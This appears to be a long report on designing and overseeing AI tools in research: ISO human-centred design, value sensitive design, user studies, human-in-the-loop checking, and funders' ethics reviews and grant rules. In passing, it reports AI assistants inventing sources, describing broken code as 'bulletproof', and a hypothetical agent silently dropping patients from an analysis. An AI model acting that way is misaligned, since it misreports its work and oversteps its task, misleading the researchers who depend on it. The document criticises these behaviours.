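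1. Designers describe the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, and the technical, physical and social setting they work in.
2. They specify what users need to achieve, in terms that somebody can test later. The standard's own example is that 90% of intended users can divert a phone call to voicemail.
3. They produce possible solutions, beginning with cheap sketches, because people become reluctant to change a prototype that took a lot of money to build.
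4. They evaluate the design by having users carry out tasks with it, since watching a demonstration reveals much less.

Designers can begin with any of these activities, and they repeat them because some needs emerge only when people have a design to react to. The standard also warns that automating whatever the technology can do and leaving the remaining work to people is likely to produce an ineffective design. Much of the AI in research is designed this way. For example, a model writes the literature review and the researcher is left to check the references.

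Value sensitive design identifies the values of everyone a technology affects and builds them into technical choices. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations establish whom the technology affects, including people who never use it, and what the values at stake mean. Empirical investigations use interviews, observation or experiments to find out how people rank those values and whether they act as they say they do. Technical investigations examine how the technology's features help or hinder those values, and then change the features.

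Friedman and her collaborators applied this to cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. They first defined informed consent by five criteria, such as disclosure and comprehension. They then found that browsers in 1999 still accepted all cookies by default and did not explain the potential harms and benefits. In response, they modified the Mozilla browser to list cookies in a sidebar as sites set them. Their evaluations during this work changed both the software and their definition of informed consent. They added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent start to accept or refuse by rote.

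### How researchers search with AI

Designers learn about the context of use partly by watching people work. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to say what they were thinking while they searched the literature. In remote sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, participants used an AI tool of their choice and two commercial ones: Research Rabbit, which finds papers through networks of citations, and Elicit, which uses language models to extract and summarise papers' contents. They identified possible research directions, outlined a review and judged AI-written summaries.

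Nine of them were troubled that they could not tell where the tools found papers or how the tools selected them. Seven noticed that the answers were worded just as confidently whether or not a clear answer existed. One, who had given up on such tools, said, "No matter what question you ask, the platform always gives you an answer." Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. Participants also missed features of older search engines, such as filters for date and author, and wanted better links to their reference management software.

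All 15 relied on shortcuts to decide what to trust, such as whether they recognised an author. When they didn't recognise one, they looked at things like the methods, the number of citations and the journal. Recognising authors works fairly well for an expert, but a newcomer doesn't know the names, and the habit favours researchers who are already famous.

The study shows where people hesitated and why, but not whether AI made their outlines better or worse, because nobody scored them. Gautam and colleagues set the tasks, both tools have changed since, and talking aloud can alter how people reason. Many of the doctoral students had also learned to do research before AI tools were common, so students who start now may check less.

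### A literature-review assistant

Suppose a university develops its own literature-review assistant with the Raynaud's group. The first version takes a question and returns a fluent two-page essay with references.

Following the ISO standard, the designers sit with the doctoral student while she works. They learn that she has to find every trial of fish oil, defend each exclusion to her supervisor and move the papers into her reference manager. They then write requirements they can test. Users of the assistant should find at least 38 of the 40 relevant papers that a librarian has already found by hand, and should be able to trace any sentence to its source within 30 seconds.

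The designers sketch screens on paper, then build a prototype that puts each claim beside the passage it came from. They give six students the prototype and 30 summaries, three of which are deliberately wrong. Most students press "accept all" and miss the errors. The designers remove the button, and in the next version users judge a few papers themselves before they see the assistant's verdict.

With value sensitive design, the team would start by asking whom the review could affect. Patients may receive or miss a treatment because of it, and the assistant may never show some researchers' papers to anyone. The designers have to decide what fairness to those researchers means. They might decide that a sound trial should have the same chance of inclusion whether it appears in an obscure journal or a famous one.

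They then interview patients, who might care less about how many attacks they have than about whether they can work outdoors in winter. Finally, they examine the software and find that it ranks papers by citations, which places recent trials and trials that found no effect lower in the list. The table shows how the assistant could change.

| Feature | First version | After study of users and tasks | After study of values |
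|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Fluent essay | Each claim beside its source passage | Also states where trials disagree or evidence is missing |
| Order of papers | Most cited first | Filters for date, author and type of study | Citations no longer set the order, and trials with no effect are easy to find |
| Excluded papers | Hidden | Listed with reasons for the student | List published with the review, so that other researchers can object |
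| Results extracted | Those that papers report most often | Those the student selects | Also those that patients consider important |
| Checking | One button accepts everything | User judges a sample first | Software logs which papers a person has read, so that readers can tell |

A careful team could cover much of the last column by following the ISO standard, which also has designers identify people whom a system affects indirectly. But a team that spends its time watching users can easily forget these people, and value sensitive design makes that less likely.

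Every addition also takes up some of the student's attention. If the assistant required a written reason for excluding each of 400 search results, she would probably start pasting the same reason each time, much as people click through cookie notices. The designers would have to find out how many decisions she can make carefully, and ask for those decisions only on the papers where a mistake would matter most.

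### What researchers mind about their assistants

For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who used language models as research assistants to keep a diary of misfires, moments in their everyday work when a response did not fit the situation. Two weeks later, the researchers met in four workshops, grouped by field, of about three hours each. They worked out which values each misfire had put at risk. They then chose pictures as metaphors for how they would like to interact with a model, and turned these into sketches of software features.

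Many of the failures were familiar, such as invented sources and code that ChatGPT described as "bulletproof" but that did not work. Others would be harder for a reference checker or a standard test to catch. One participant asked a broad question about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked for advice on protecting research participants from distress. The response suggested that the study failed to follow its own approach of learning from lived experience because it left out people in the middle of a mental health crisis.

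Participants repeatedly named scientific integrity and reliability. They also named intellectual humility, replicability and nuance, and broader commitments such as sustainability, care and respect. One group noticed that reliability and sustainability can conflict. For example, running a model five times to see whether its answer is stable uses about five times the energy.

Their proposals included a world map showing where the material behind an answer came from, sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use. Several groups also considered not using the model a proper response to a misfire. This position is more limited than the AI Accountability Lab's default of non-use, because it lets researchers decide case by case. An assistant should therefore let a researcher stop halfway and take her work with her, and its developers should not assume that falling use is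 a fault to correct with reminders.

The team recruited through its own academic networks. Eight of the 12 participants worked in AI, human-computer interaction or design, and none worked in a laboratory science. The team asked participants to record misfires in their diaries, so the diaries cannot show how common misfires are. A few participants had none to report. Many also struggled to connect an incident to a value and to turn a value into a feature, so designers should expect such workshops to produce good complaints more readily than finished specifications.

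### Laboratories and field sites

In much of science, researchers cannot stop to type a question to an AI tool. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work in fields such as nuclear fusion, biochemistry and primate behaviour, meeting them at their workplaces where possible. The scientists walked the interviewers through their usual tasks, described what kept them from using AI, and sketched an ideal assistant.

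The scientists' main concern was how much time they could lose if AI made a mistake. One neuroscientist spends about six months acquiring and training rats and another three building the devices he implants in their brains. The surgery takes eight hours or more. When weighing how much time AI saves, he also asked, "how much time does it cost me if it's wrong?" Laboratory conditions were another obstacle to using AI. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks to prevent contamination, and Wi-Fi can interfere with recordings from a rat's brain. Scientists also rely on knowledge they find hard to put into words, such as how a robot moves when something is wrong with it.

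The sketches showed assistants that bore little resemblance to chatbots. They would keep a laboratory's collective knowledge, monitor equipment and scientists' fatigue, scout field sites by drone or help with physical chores. In one participant's laboratory, a colleague had left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and delayed the work by weeks. A simple alarm would have helped more than generated text. Most participants wanted AI to stay in the background until they called on it, though several made an exception for serious mistakes that were about to happen.

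Some of these ideas would affect colleagues who had not asked for them. One biochemist wanted an assistant to record her mistakes and warn the next person who used the same protocol. A laboratory head could use that record to decide whose contract to renew. A monitor that reads heart rates would be even more intrusive. Testing it only with the scientist who proposed it might not reveal the problem, but a conceptual investigation would, because it starts with identifying the people the device affects.

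Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were probably more open to AI than most scientists, and many were early in their careers. The interviewers could not watch the delicate work. They also showed participants how ChatGPT could identify a part in a photograph of a computer circuit board, which may have encouraged them to imagine assistants with cameras. Nobody has built or tested the five designs, so the study is better evidence about the obstacles than about the solutions.

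### What a human check achieves

Designers of research tools usually rely on a human in the loop, meaning that a person must check or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Funders that use AI to sort grant proposals do the same. The protection this provides depends on how many errors the person catches.

Suppose an assistant summarises 200 papers and gets 10 wrong. A checker who catches 60% of the errors corrects 6 and leaves 4, which cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%. At three minutes a summary, this takes her ten hours. If she also wrongly "corrects" 2% of the 190 good summaries, she introduces about 4 new errors, leaving about 8 summaries wrong, only two fewer than before she started.

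She also cannot tell how well she has done, because after she finds 6 errors there could be 4 left or none. One way to estimate this is to add 10 known errors to the batch beforehand. If she catches 6 of those, her catch rate is probably around 60%, and the 6 real errors she found suggest there were about 10. The estimate is rough, since with only 10 planted errors her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. It also assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

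If a second checker caught 60% of the remaining four errors, 1.6 would be left on average. She would probably catch fewer, because the errors that one careful reader misses tend to be the plausible ones.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. They argue that organisations have to assign the task deliberately, train people for it and give them time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes similar philosophical conditions from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own attention, and the intention to do the job properly.

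The European Union's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), legislators have postponed the main high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027. A literature-review assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the requirements would suit it well. Whoever checks its output needs time, competence, evidence and the authority to reject it.

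People check AI output less when checking takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 experiment, people reviewing AI-suggested labels revised fewer of them when they had to supply the corrections themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 2,784 participants and adds that those with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors. Research on time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, concludes that the effect may depend on the task. But someone with one hour to check 200 summaries has 18 seconds for each, which is too little to open the papers.

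Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% otherwise. Very experienced readers did better, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A department that has its newest student check AI output is therefore relying on the person most likely to accept its errors.

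Someone checking an AI's output needs something to compare it with. An explanation from the model can mislead them by sounding convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. This favours showing the source passage over asking the model for a justification. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, which is a good reason for S.K. to code some of the Raynaud's interviews blind.

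If a student finds that her supervisor's AI agent has dropped twelve patients from the analysis, she needs the authority to stop the paper. A rule that lets any author withhold approval until someone has answered her objection in writing would help. So would reviewing how often checkers reject the AI's outputs. If a department's checkers have approved 3,000 outputs and rejected none, either the model is excellent or the checkers don't feel able to reject its work.

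Some evidence suggests that over-reliance is a smaller problem in real work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. All four that did not detect it gave specialists tasks from their own field, and the studies that detected it under similar conditions found it much weaker. Researchers checking their own data have a lot at stake, so they may do better than the online workers. But the radiologists were also specialists reading familiar images, and many authors admit to pasting in references without checking them.

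A human check can also fail by overruling a model that is right. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. As models improve, a university should measure what a check adds and move people to the steps where they add most. One such step is looking for patterns across many outputs, which Gaube and colleagues distinguish from checking outputs one at a time. Somebody who checks single summaries would probably never notice that the assistant keeps leaving out trials published in Japanese.

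### Limits of participation

Researchers may prefer a tool that agrees with them. A tired student could easily rate a tool that writes a fluent essay above one that shows her three trials contradicting her hypothesis, and if the designers follow her ratings, they will make the tool less rigorous. Designers can guard against this by measuring more than satisfaction. The ISO standard's definition of usability also includes effectiveness, which is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals. According to the standard, effectiveness can matter more than users' preferences in safety-critical and mission-critical systems, and a university can reasonably extend that to research. If users like one version better but catch fewer planted errors with it, the designers should choose the other. Users don't always want flattery, and Gautam and colleagues observed several researchers who distrusted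 their tools for sounding so sure.

User-centred design can also neglect people who aren't users. None of the studies of researchers recruited members of the public or people who take part in research. Hou and colleagues came closest to including technicians, but their interviewees were mostly students and scientists. The design methods themselves cover more people. The ISO standard uses "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" to emphasise effects on people other than users, and its definition of a user includes those who maintain a system or use its output.

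But identifying people does not give them influence. If patients want the assistant to extract results about working life and the researchers want a shorter table, designers following the standard should resolve the conflict and record their reasons, but the standard does not specify whose interests should come first. The university could pay two patients and a technician to join the design group, and require the group to answer their objections in writing before it releases the tool. Two patients cannot represent all patients, but they can raise problems that nobody else in the group would think of.

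The participatory studies are also small, and none shows that participation leads to better research. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) has similar limits. It presents a set of 24 cards, built on value sensitive design, that prompt designers to weigh values against possible harms. In a survey of 30 designers and interviews with 12, participants found the toolkit clear and thought it valuable, but the team did not test whether they went on to design better products.

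Still, small studies are a good way to find out why people don't use something. The designers who tried the first version of the toolkit liked its contents but found it too separate from their everyday software, so the team rebuilt it inside an online whiteboard that many designers already use. Testing whether a design improves research requires an experiment. A university could randomly assign 100 researchers to one of two versions of its literature-review assistant, set them all the same question, and compare how many relevant trials they missed, how many planted errors they let through and how long they took. The ideas to test would come from workshops.

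All this assumes that the university can change the tool, which it often cannot do because it has bought the same product as thousands of other customers. According to the ISO standard, an organisation that commissions a custom system can influence the design directly, whereas the makers of a generic product consult representative users they choose themselves. A university can still have its researchers try several products on real tasks before it buys one, and it can join other universities in asking for changes. It can also build its own interface on top of a supplier's model, with the source passages and filters its researchers need.

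A university that subscribes to an AI assistant has most control over the work around it. Under the standard, user requirements can include changes to an organisation and its working practices, and an interactive system can include its training and support. If the supplier insists on keeping an "accept all" button, the department can have students judge 20 randomly chosen papers before they open the assistant. But these workarounds take up researchers' time, and Arzberger and colleagues warn against making users responsible for fixing systems they did not build. If the workarounds take longer than the assistant saves, the university should cancel the subscription.

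## What funders can require and pay for

Paying patients to join a design group costs money, as does giving people time to check AI's output. Much of a university's research money comes from funders such as government agencies and charities. They decide what a supervisor must write in a grant application, what the grant will pay for, and what the research group must show at the end, although they cannot supervise a student's daily use of AI.

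The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) began in 2013 as a call to stop judging researchers by a few metrics. DORA's *A Practical Guide to Implementing Responsible Research Assessment at Research Funding Organizations* (2026) identifies five moments when a funder can influence research: designing a programme, choosing proposals, setting the terms of grants, monitoring them, and communicating with the people they affect. The guide also argues that funders' criteria shape universities' strategies and the behaviour of researchers generally.

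The timing of a requirement matters because every applicant has to complete the application form, while a grant condition binds only the winners. Suppose 500 groups apply for 50 grants, and a new question about social risks takes each group five hours to answer. Together they spend 2,500 hours on it, and the 450 groups that receive nothing account for 2,250 of those hours. Asking only the winners would take 250 hours, but by then they would have planned and costed their projects.

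### Four questions for one project

Responsible research and innovation is a policy tradition in which researchers and funders are expected to consider the effects of their work while they can still change it. *Implementing Responsible Innovation* uses the version that Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten proposed in 2013, which has four dimensions. Anticipation means working out what a project could lead to, including unintended effects. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means bringing other people into the discussion early enough to influence it, and responsiveness means being able to change course as a result.

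Suppose the Raynaud's group wants a grant to develop AI that estimates each patient's risk of scleroderma from images of the small blood vessels at the base of the fingernails. Scleroderma is a serious disease that hardens the skin and can damage organs, and Raynaud's sometimes precedes it.

| Dimension | A question for the group | How the project might change |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Who else would want these predictions? | Insurers might use them to refuse cover, so the group writes a licence that forbids this |
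| Reflexivity | Why do we assume that an early warning helps patients? | The study also measures patients' anxiety and whether doctors treat them differently |
| Inclusion | Whose images and opinions are missing? | The group pays patients with darker skin, whose vessels can be harder to photograph, to help plan the study |
| Responsiveness | What finding would make us change the plan? | If the software misses far more cases among some patients, the group postpones the clinical test and collects more images |

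Of the four dimensions, responsiveness depends most on the funder. The group can postpone its clinical test only if the grant allows it to move deadlines and money. If the funder insists on the original schedule, the other three dimensions become much less useful.

*Implementing Responsible Innovation* describes a British research hub that required every proposal for its internal funding to include a section on responsible innovation. The team interviewed 14 people and worked closely with two projects. It concluded that research programmes, which sit between projects and universities in size, do much to turn a funder's general policy into practice. However, the team belonged to the hub and wanted to strengthen responsible innovation there. Both projects had also volunteered, so the study shows little about how the requirement affects reluctant researchers. Each project lasted only 12 months,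 and one held its workshop halfway through, which left little time to act on it.

### When responsibility becomes a form

Critics of these requirements usually say that researchers learn to write the expected paragraph and carry on as before. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argued that ethics approval had become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, similarly complain that scholars from the humanities and social sciences often join technical projects late and work on a peripheral part, after others have settled the aims.

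Competition for money makes this worse. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), funders' criteria tend to refer only to public benefits, so applicants have little incentive to mention harms. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that the impact statements researchers write for AI conferences also often emphasise benefits.

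The ethics procedure can discourage applicants from declaring issues. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants to the European Union's 2014–2020 research programme completed an ethics checklist, and only those who declared an issue had to write an additional annex. Applicants could therefore save work by declaring none. The programme partly addressed this in its Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme, where outside experts screened most of the proposals in line for funding.

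Language models make written statements even weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the project, because they can produce a plausible page on bias and privacy in seconds. A funder would learn more by asking the applicants a question about the project.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American ethics boards protect the people who take part in research, but federal rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. Much AI research has no human participants, so the boards never see it. Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the procedure:

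1. Everyone who applies for certain grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) writes a short statement. It sets out the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and explains how the research design will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics from different fields comment on each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
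4. The panel clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond, in several rounds if necessary.
5. The panel makes a recommendation. HAI keeps the final decision, and it releases no money until the process is complete.

In the first year, the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for responses on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Reviewers raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the small proposals, but they suggested a specific way to reduce a risk on only six. Applicants noticed this, and their most consistent request was for more help thinking the problems through.

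One team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a discussion, the team described how it would protect its data and agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper. This was only a modest improvement, because a company that copied the sensor could leave the protections out.

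Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that 58% of them (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) thought the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change. One of the four was considering rebuilding a whole smart-buildings project around privacy. Another interviewee said the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

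Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few people had applied because of the review. The study also had no comparison group. The results are reasonable evidence that the review makes researchers think about social risks and sometimes changes their plans, but nobody has measured whether it reduces harm. Making the review compulsory probably mattered, since 37% of respondents whose projects the panel had cleared without further questions would take part again only if they had to.

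Stanford HAI (2024) reported to the US National Science Foundation that the review had since grown to cover more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias was a risk in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. One team planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised, while using the examples in the statement's template, that its software could help somebody design poisons. The team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found no adequate guidance, and returned to the panel for advice. The case led the panel to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

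Stanford HAI still uses the review. Its *2026 Seed Grants* call for proposals, which closed in August, required a one-page statement for grants of up to $75,000 and listed the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. This gives the review more weight, but applicants who expect a frank statement to count against them may play down the risks, as some did in the early rounds by naming a risk only to argue that it was unlikely. The organisers responded then by requiring all applicants to describe how they would reduce the risks they named.

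### Promises after the award

A review before the award cannot cover every ethical problem, because such problems often arise during a project, as partnerships and expectations change (Huang and Wittmayer, 2026). For example, a company might offer to buy the Raynaud's group's software after two years, or the group might replace a model that suggests diagnoses with an agent that orders tests.

Conferences can catch some problems when they review papers. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). But by the time a paper is submitted, the researchers have already chosen their data and built the system. Dawson and colleagues recommend reviewing projects retrospectively as well as before they start.

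The funder is well placed to carry out this review because it already asks for reports. Bernstein and colleagues planned to examine researchers' commitments each year. HAI's 2026 call asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the promised safeguards. A funder could also ask what the group did about each promised safeguard and what problems it had not foreseen, and hold back the last tenth of the grant until the group answers. It should pay groups that report unforeseen problems as readily as those that report none, because otherwise groups would have a reason not to report them.

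### Limits on applications

Some funders have responded to AI-written proposals by limiting how many each researcher can submit. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced such a limit on 17 July 2025. NIH had evidence that AI had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications each, and feared that this would strain peer review.

Since the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* explains that NIH counts an application in the year its advisory council is due to consider it, which may be the year after submission. An undated guide from the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and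 Submissions*, says the policy is "still in effect".

A cap is easy to enforce because NIH only has to count applications, and it stops the most extreme cases. But few researchers submitted more than six applications a year. Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*, a news summary, puts the share of applicants affected at 1.3%.

A cap on applications per researcher is unlikely to reduce the total much. Suppose 10,000 researchers apply, of whom 130 submit eight applications each and the rest average 1.5, for a total of 15,845. A limit of six would remove 260 applications, or less than 2%. If AI then made applications easier to write and the other researchers averaged two each, the total would rise to 20,520 despite the cap. Similarly, most of the growth in mathematics papers on arXiv came from additional authors.

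Researchers who depend on many grants lose most. They include scientists who pay their own and their staff's salaries from grants, and who have to apply often when few applications succeed. Resubmissions count towards the limit, so a researcher who revises three rejected proposals has only three applications left for new ideas. Applications with several principal investigators count too, so a senior scientist with one application left might turn down a joint proposal with a junior colleague. The colleague would then lose a valuable partner even though she was far from the limit herself.

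NIH also introduced a rule that applications do not count as the applicants' original ideas if AI has substantially developed them or any of their sections (Norton, 2025). Universities have to interpret this rule. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that their application complies, and warns that fabricated citations and other improper uses of AI could lead to a misconduct review or the loss of a grant.

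The originality rule is much harder to enforce than the cap, because the word "substantially" causes the same problem here as in journals' disclosure rules. The rule could also be unfair, because a researcher at a wealthy university can ask a professional grant writer to improve her proposal, while one who lacks such help and relies on a chatbot risks breaking the rule. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* instead allowed applicants to use AI in writing their proposals and held them responsible for accuracy and novelty.

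Many funders may not be asking applicants about AI. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that 61% of 535 grant applicants in Oxford University Press's survey said nobody had asked them to declare their use of AI.

### Paying for people as well as computers

Funders can also pay for the support that researchers lack. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, made AI skills one of the six priorities in its AI strategy. *Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community* (Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley, 2026) used interviews, consultations and workshops to identify gaps in general knowledge of AI, in applying it within particular disciplines, and in using it responsibly. It also found that training was fragmented and that universities had trouble keeping technical staff.

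Stanfield and colleagues recommend that UKRI appoint AI Skills Champions, direct people to selected training, and give stronger guidance on responsible use. They also want UKRI to evaluate existing ways of retaining technical staff and to plan people, data and computing together. These proposals fit the problems they found, but no trial has shown that they would work. A champion with no working time set aside for the role could easily end up doing little more than forwarding emails about courses.

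Grant rules partly determine whether universities can keep specialists. A one-year project may need a machine learning engineer for only a month, which is too little work to build a career on. If ten projects each paid for 22 days of an engineer's time, the university could offer one person a full-time job, provided the funder allowed it. HAI's 2026 seed grants, for example, can pay research staff, but cover outside consultants and general staff only in limited circumstances and with special permission.

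Universities may be unable to afford specialists. Bridges (2026), in *Policy update*, reports that UK universities lost £6.2 billion on research grants in 2023–24 because the grants did not cover the full cost of the work. In a survey of 74 English universities, 35.6% were reducing support for research facilities and equipment. If UKRI wants shared AI staff, it will probably have to pay their salaries.

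The case for doing so is that computing achieves little if nobody can help researchers use it. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) provide relevant evidence from 12.8 million papers outside computer science, drawn from 360 institutions. They measured each paper's use of AI knowledge by the share of its references that were to AI research, then divided the papers into four groups by how strong the first author's institution was in AI.

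A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of AI references was associated with 4.7% more citations over five years in the weakest group of institutions, 6.9% more in the next group, 5.4% more in the third and 5.1% more in the strongest. Tan and colleagues think that institutions in the middle know enough about AI to use it well but stay closer to the problems of other fields. They conclude that computing and technical expertise may not be enough, and recommend shared methodological services and staff who connect AI specialists with other researchers.

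The study gives this conclusion only weak support. The gaps between the middle groups and the strongest one just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even in one-sided tests. Every institution in the sample had a sustained record in AI research, so the study excluded the universities most likely to have computers but no experts. Tan and colleagues also counted references and citations rather than measuring computing access or staff. They acknowledge that references do not fully capture the use of AI tools and that their results show associations.

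Differences between career stages and fields may be more useful to funders. For first authors in roughly their first five years of publishing, citing any AI research was associated with about 1% fewer citations, after controlling for the share of references that were to AI research. A larger share helped them more than it helped senior authors. This suggests that junior researchers benefit from engaging with AI in depth, which takes time and guidance. In engineering, economics and materials science, however, a larger share was associated with fewer citations. A funder that gave extra marks to every proposal involving AI would therefore encourage some researchers to add it where their field has little use for it.

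Other evidence is mixed on whether computing yields little without shared staff. In the Swiss trial of data analysis, qualified people with access to ChatGPT still made serious errors, which a specialist might have caught. Duke retired its own model server because few people needed it. But AI agents can now install software, write code and find many of their own errors, work that researchers once took to a specialist. The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is most plausible when researchers cannot judge whether a result is right, since more computing power may then only produce wrong answers faster.

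A funder could cheaply test whether access to a specialist reduces errors in analyses. It could give computing time to 80 research groups, offer 40 of them, chosen at random, 15 days with a specialist as well, and have independent reviewers count the errors in both sets of analyses a year later.

### What counts as success

All these measures take researchers' time, and a funder that rewards the number of papers penalises them for spending it. Suppose a group has 600 hours, and that with AI's help a paper takes 100 hours to produce and another 50 to check properly. The group can publish four checked papers or six unchecked ones. If the funder counts papers, the group looks 50% more productive when it skips the checking. A funder could therefore pay for training in how to check AI's work and still give the next grant to a rival group that did no checking.

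Researchers whose grants depend on how many papers they publish gain by leaving reviewers and readers to find the errors, just as the Durham cuttermen, who were paid by the yard, gained by leaving work for other people. AI adds to the number of papers that reviewers and readers have to check.

A funder could instead ask each applicant for three pieces of work and ignore the rest. A fourth paper would then not help the application, so the applicant would have a reason to spend the time improving the other three. The three could include a dataset, a piece of software or a replication that found no effect. The main drawback is the amount of reading. Reviewers would have 600 pieces of work to assess for 200 applicants, so the funder might ask only shortlisted applicants for them.

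Some funders use narrative CVs, in which researchers describe their contributions in prose instead of listing publications. These can give credit for training students or sharing data, which a list of papers leaves out. But AI can make an ordinary career sound impressive, so each claim should point to something a reviewer can check, such as a dataset that other groups have used.

Reforming research assessment is also difficult for one funder alone. DORA has more than 27,000 signatories, yet the Global Research Council, an association of public funders that worked on DORA's guide, writes in the guide's foreword that narrow indicators remain widespread. A junior researcher who wins a grant on the strength of three careful papers may still need ten for promotion at her university. A large funder could require universities, as a condition of its grants, to stop using paper counts when they promote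 the people it supports.

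## The use of AI in judging grant proposals

Asking reviewers to read applicants' work more closely adds to an already heavy workload. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its main biomedical programme and funds about 30 of them. It needs around 200 reviewers, and the selection process costs about 3% of the programme's funding. AI may be adding to the workload. SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* reports that a new European Innovation Council scheme drew 709 proposals in its first call, which closed in February 2026, and that the council's president thought AI could be part of the reason. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess because there is no earlier call to compare with.

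Human reviewers can also be inconsistent. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, experts first score proposals remotely, and panels then interview the best candidates in each field and rank them again. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024) reports that in 2020, proposals moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the two rankings. Random shuffling would move them by an average of 3.97 places, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. This comparison is harsh, because the interviewed proposals had already scored higher than most others and may have been about equally good. The interviews also gave the panels new information, which is why the foundation considers them essential. Still, the figures suggest that the human standard AI has to match is not very precise.

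*Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from the Research on Research Institute, gives the fullest account of how funders use AI. The institute worked with 13 funders on three continents. Newman-Griffis and colleagues do not want algorithms to decide who gets money. They describe narrower uses, whose risks differ a great deal.

### What a mistake costs

AI can match proposals with reviewers, screen out weak proposals, score the others, or write the reviews.

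| Task | A typical mistake | What it costs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | The proposal goes to somebody outside its field | Time to find a replacement, or an uninformed review | The reviewer or the funder's staff |
| Screening | A strong proposal goes out before review | The applicant's chance of a grant that year | Almost nobody |
| Screening | A weak proposal stays in | A few expert reviews | The reviewers |
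| Scoring | The 31st-best proposal ranks above the 30th | One group gets another group's grant | A panel that has formed its own view |
| Writing reviews | The review describes a flaw that isn't there | Perhaps the grant, and useless feedback | The applicant, if she can see the review and reply |

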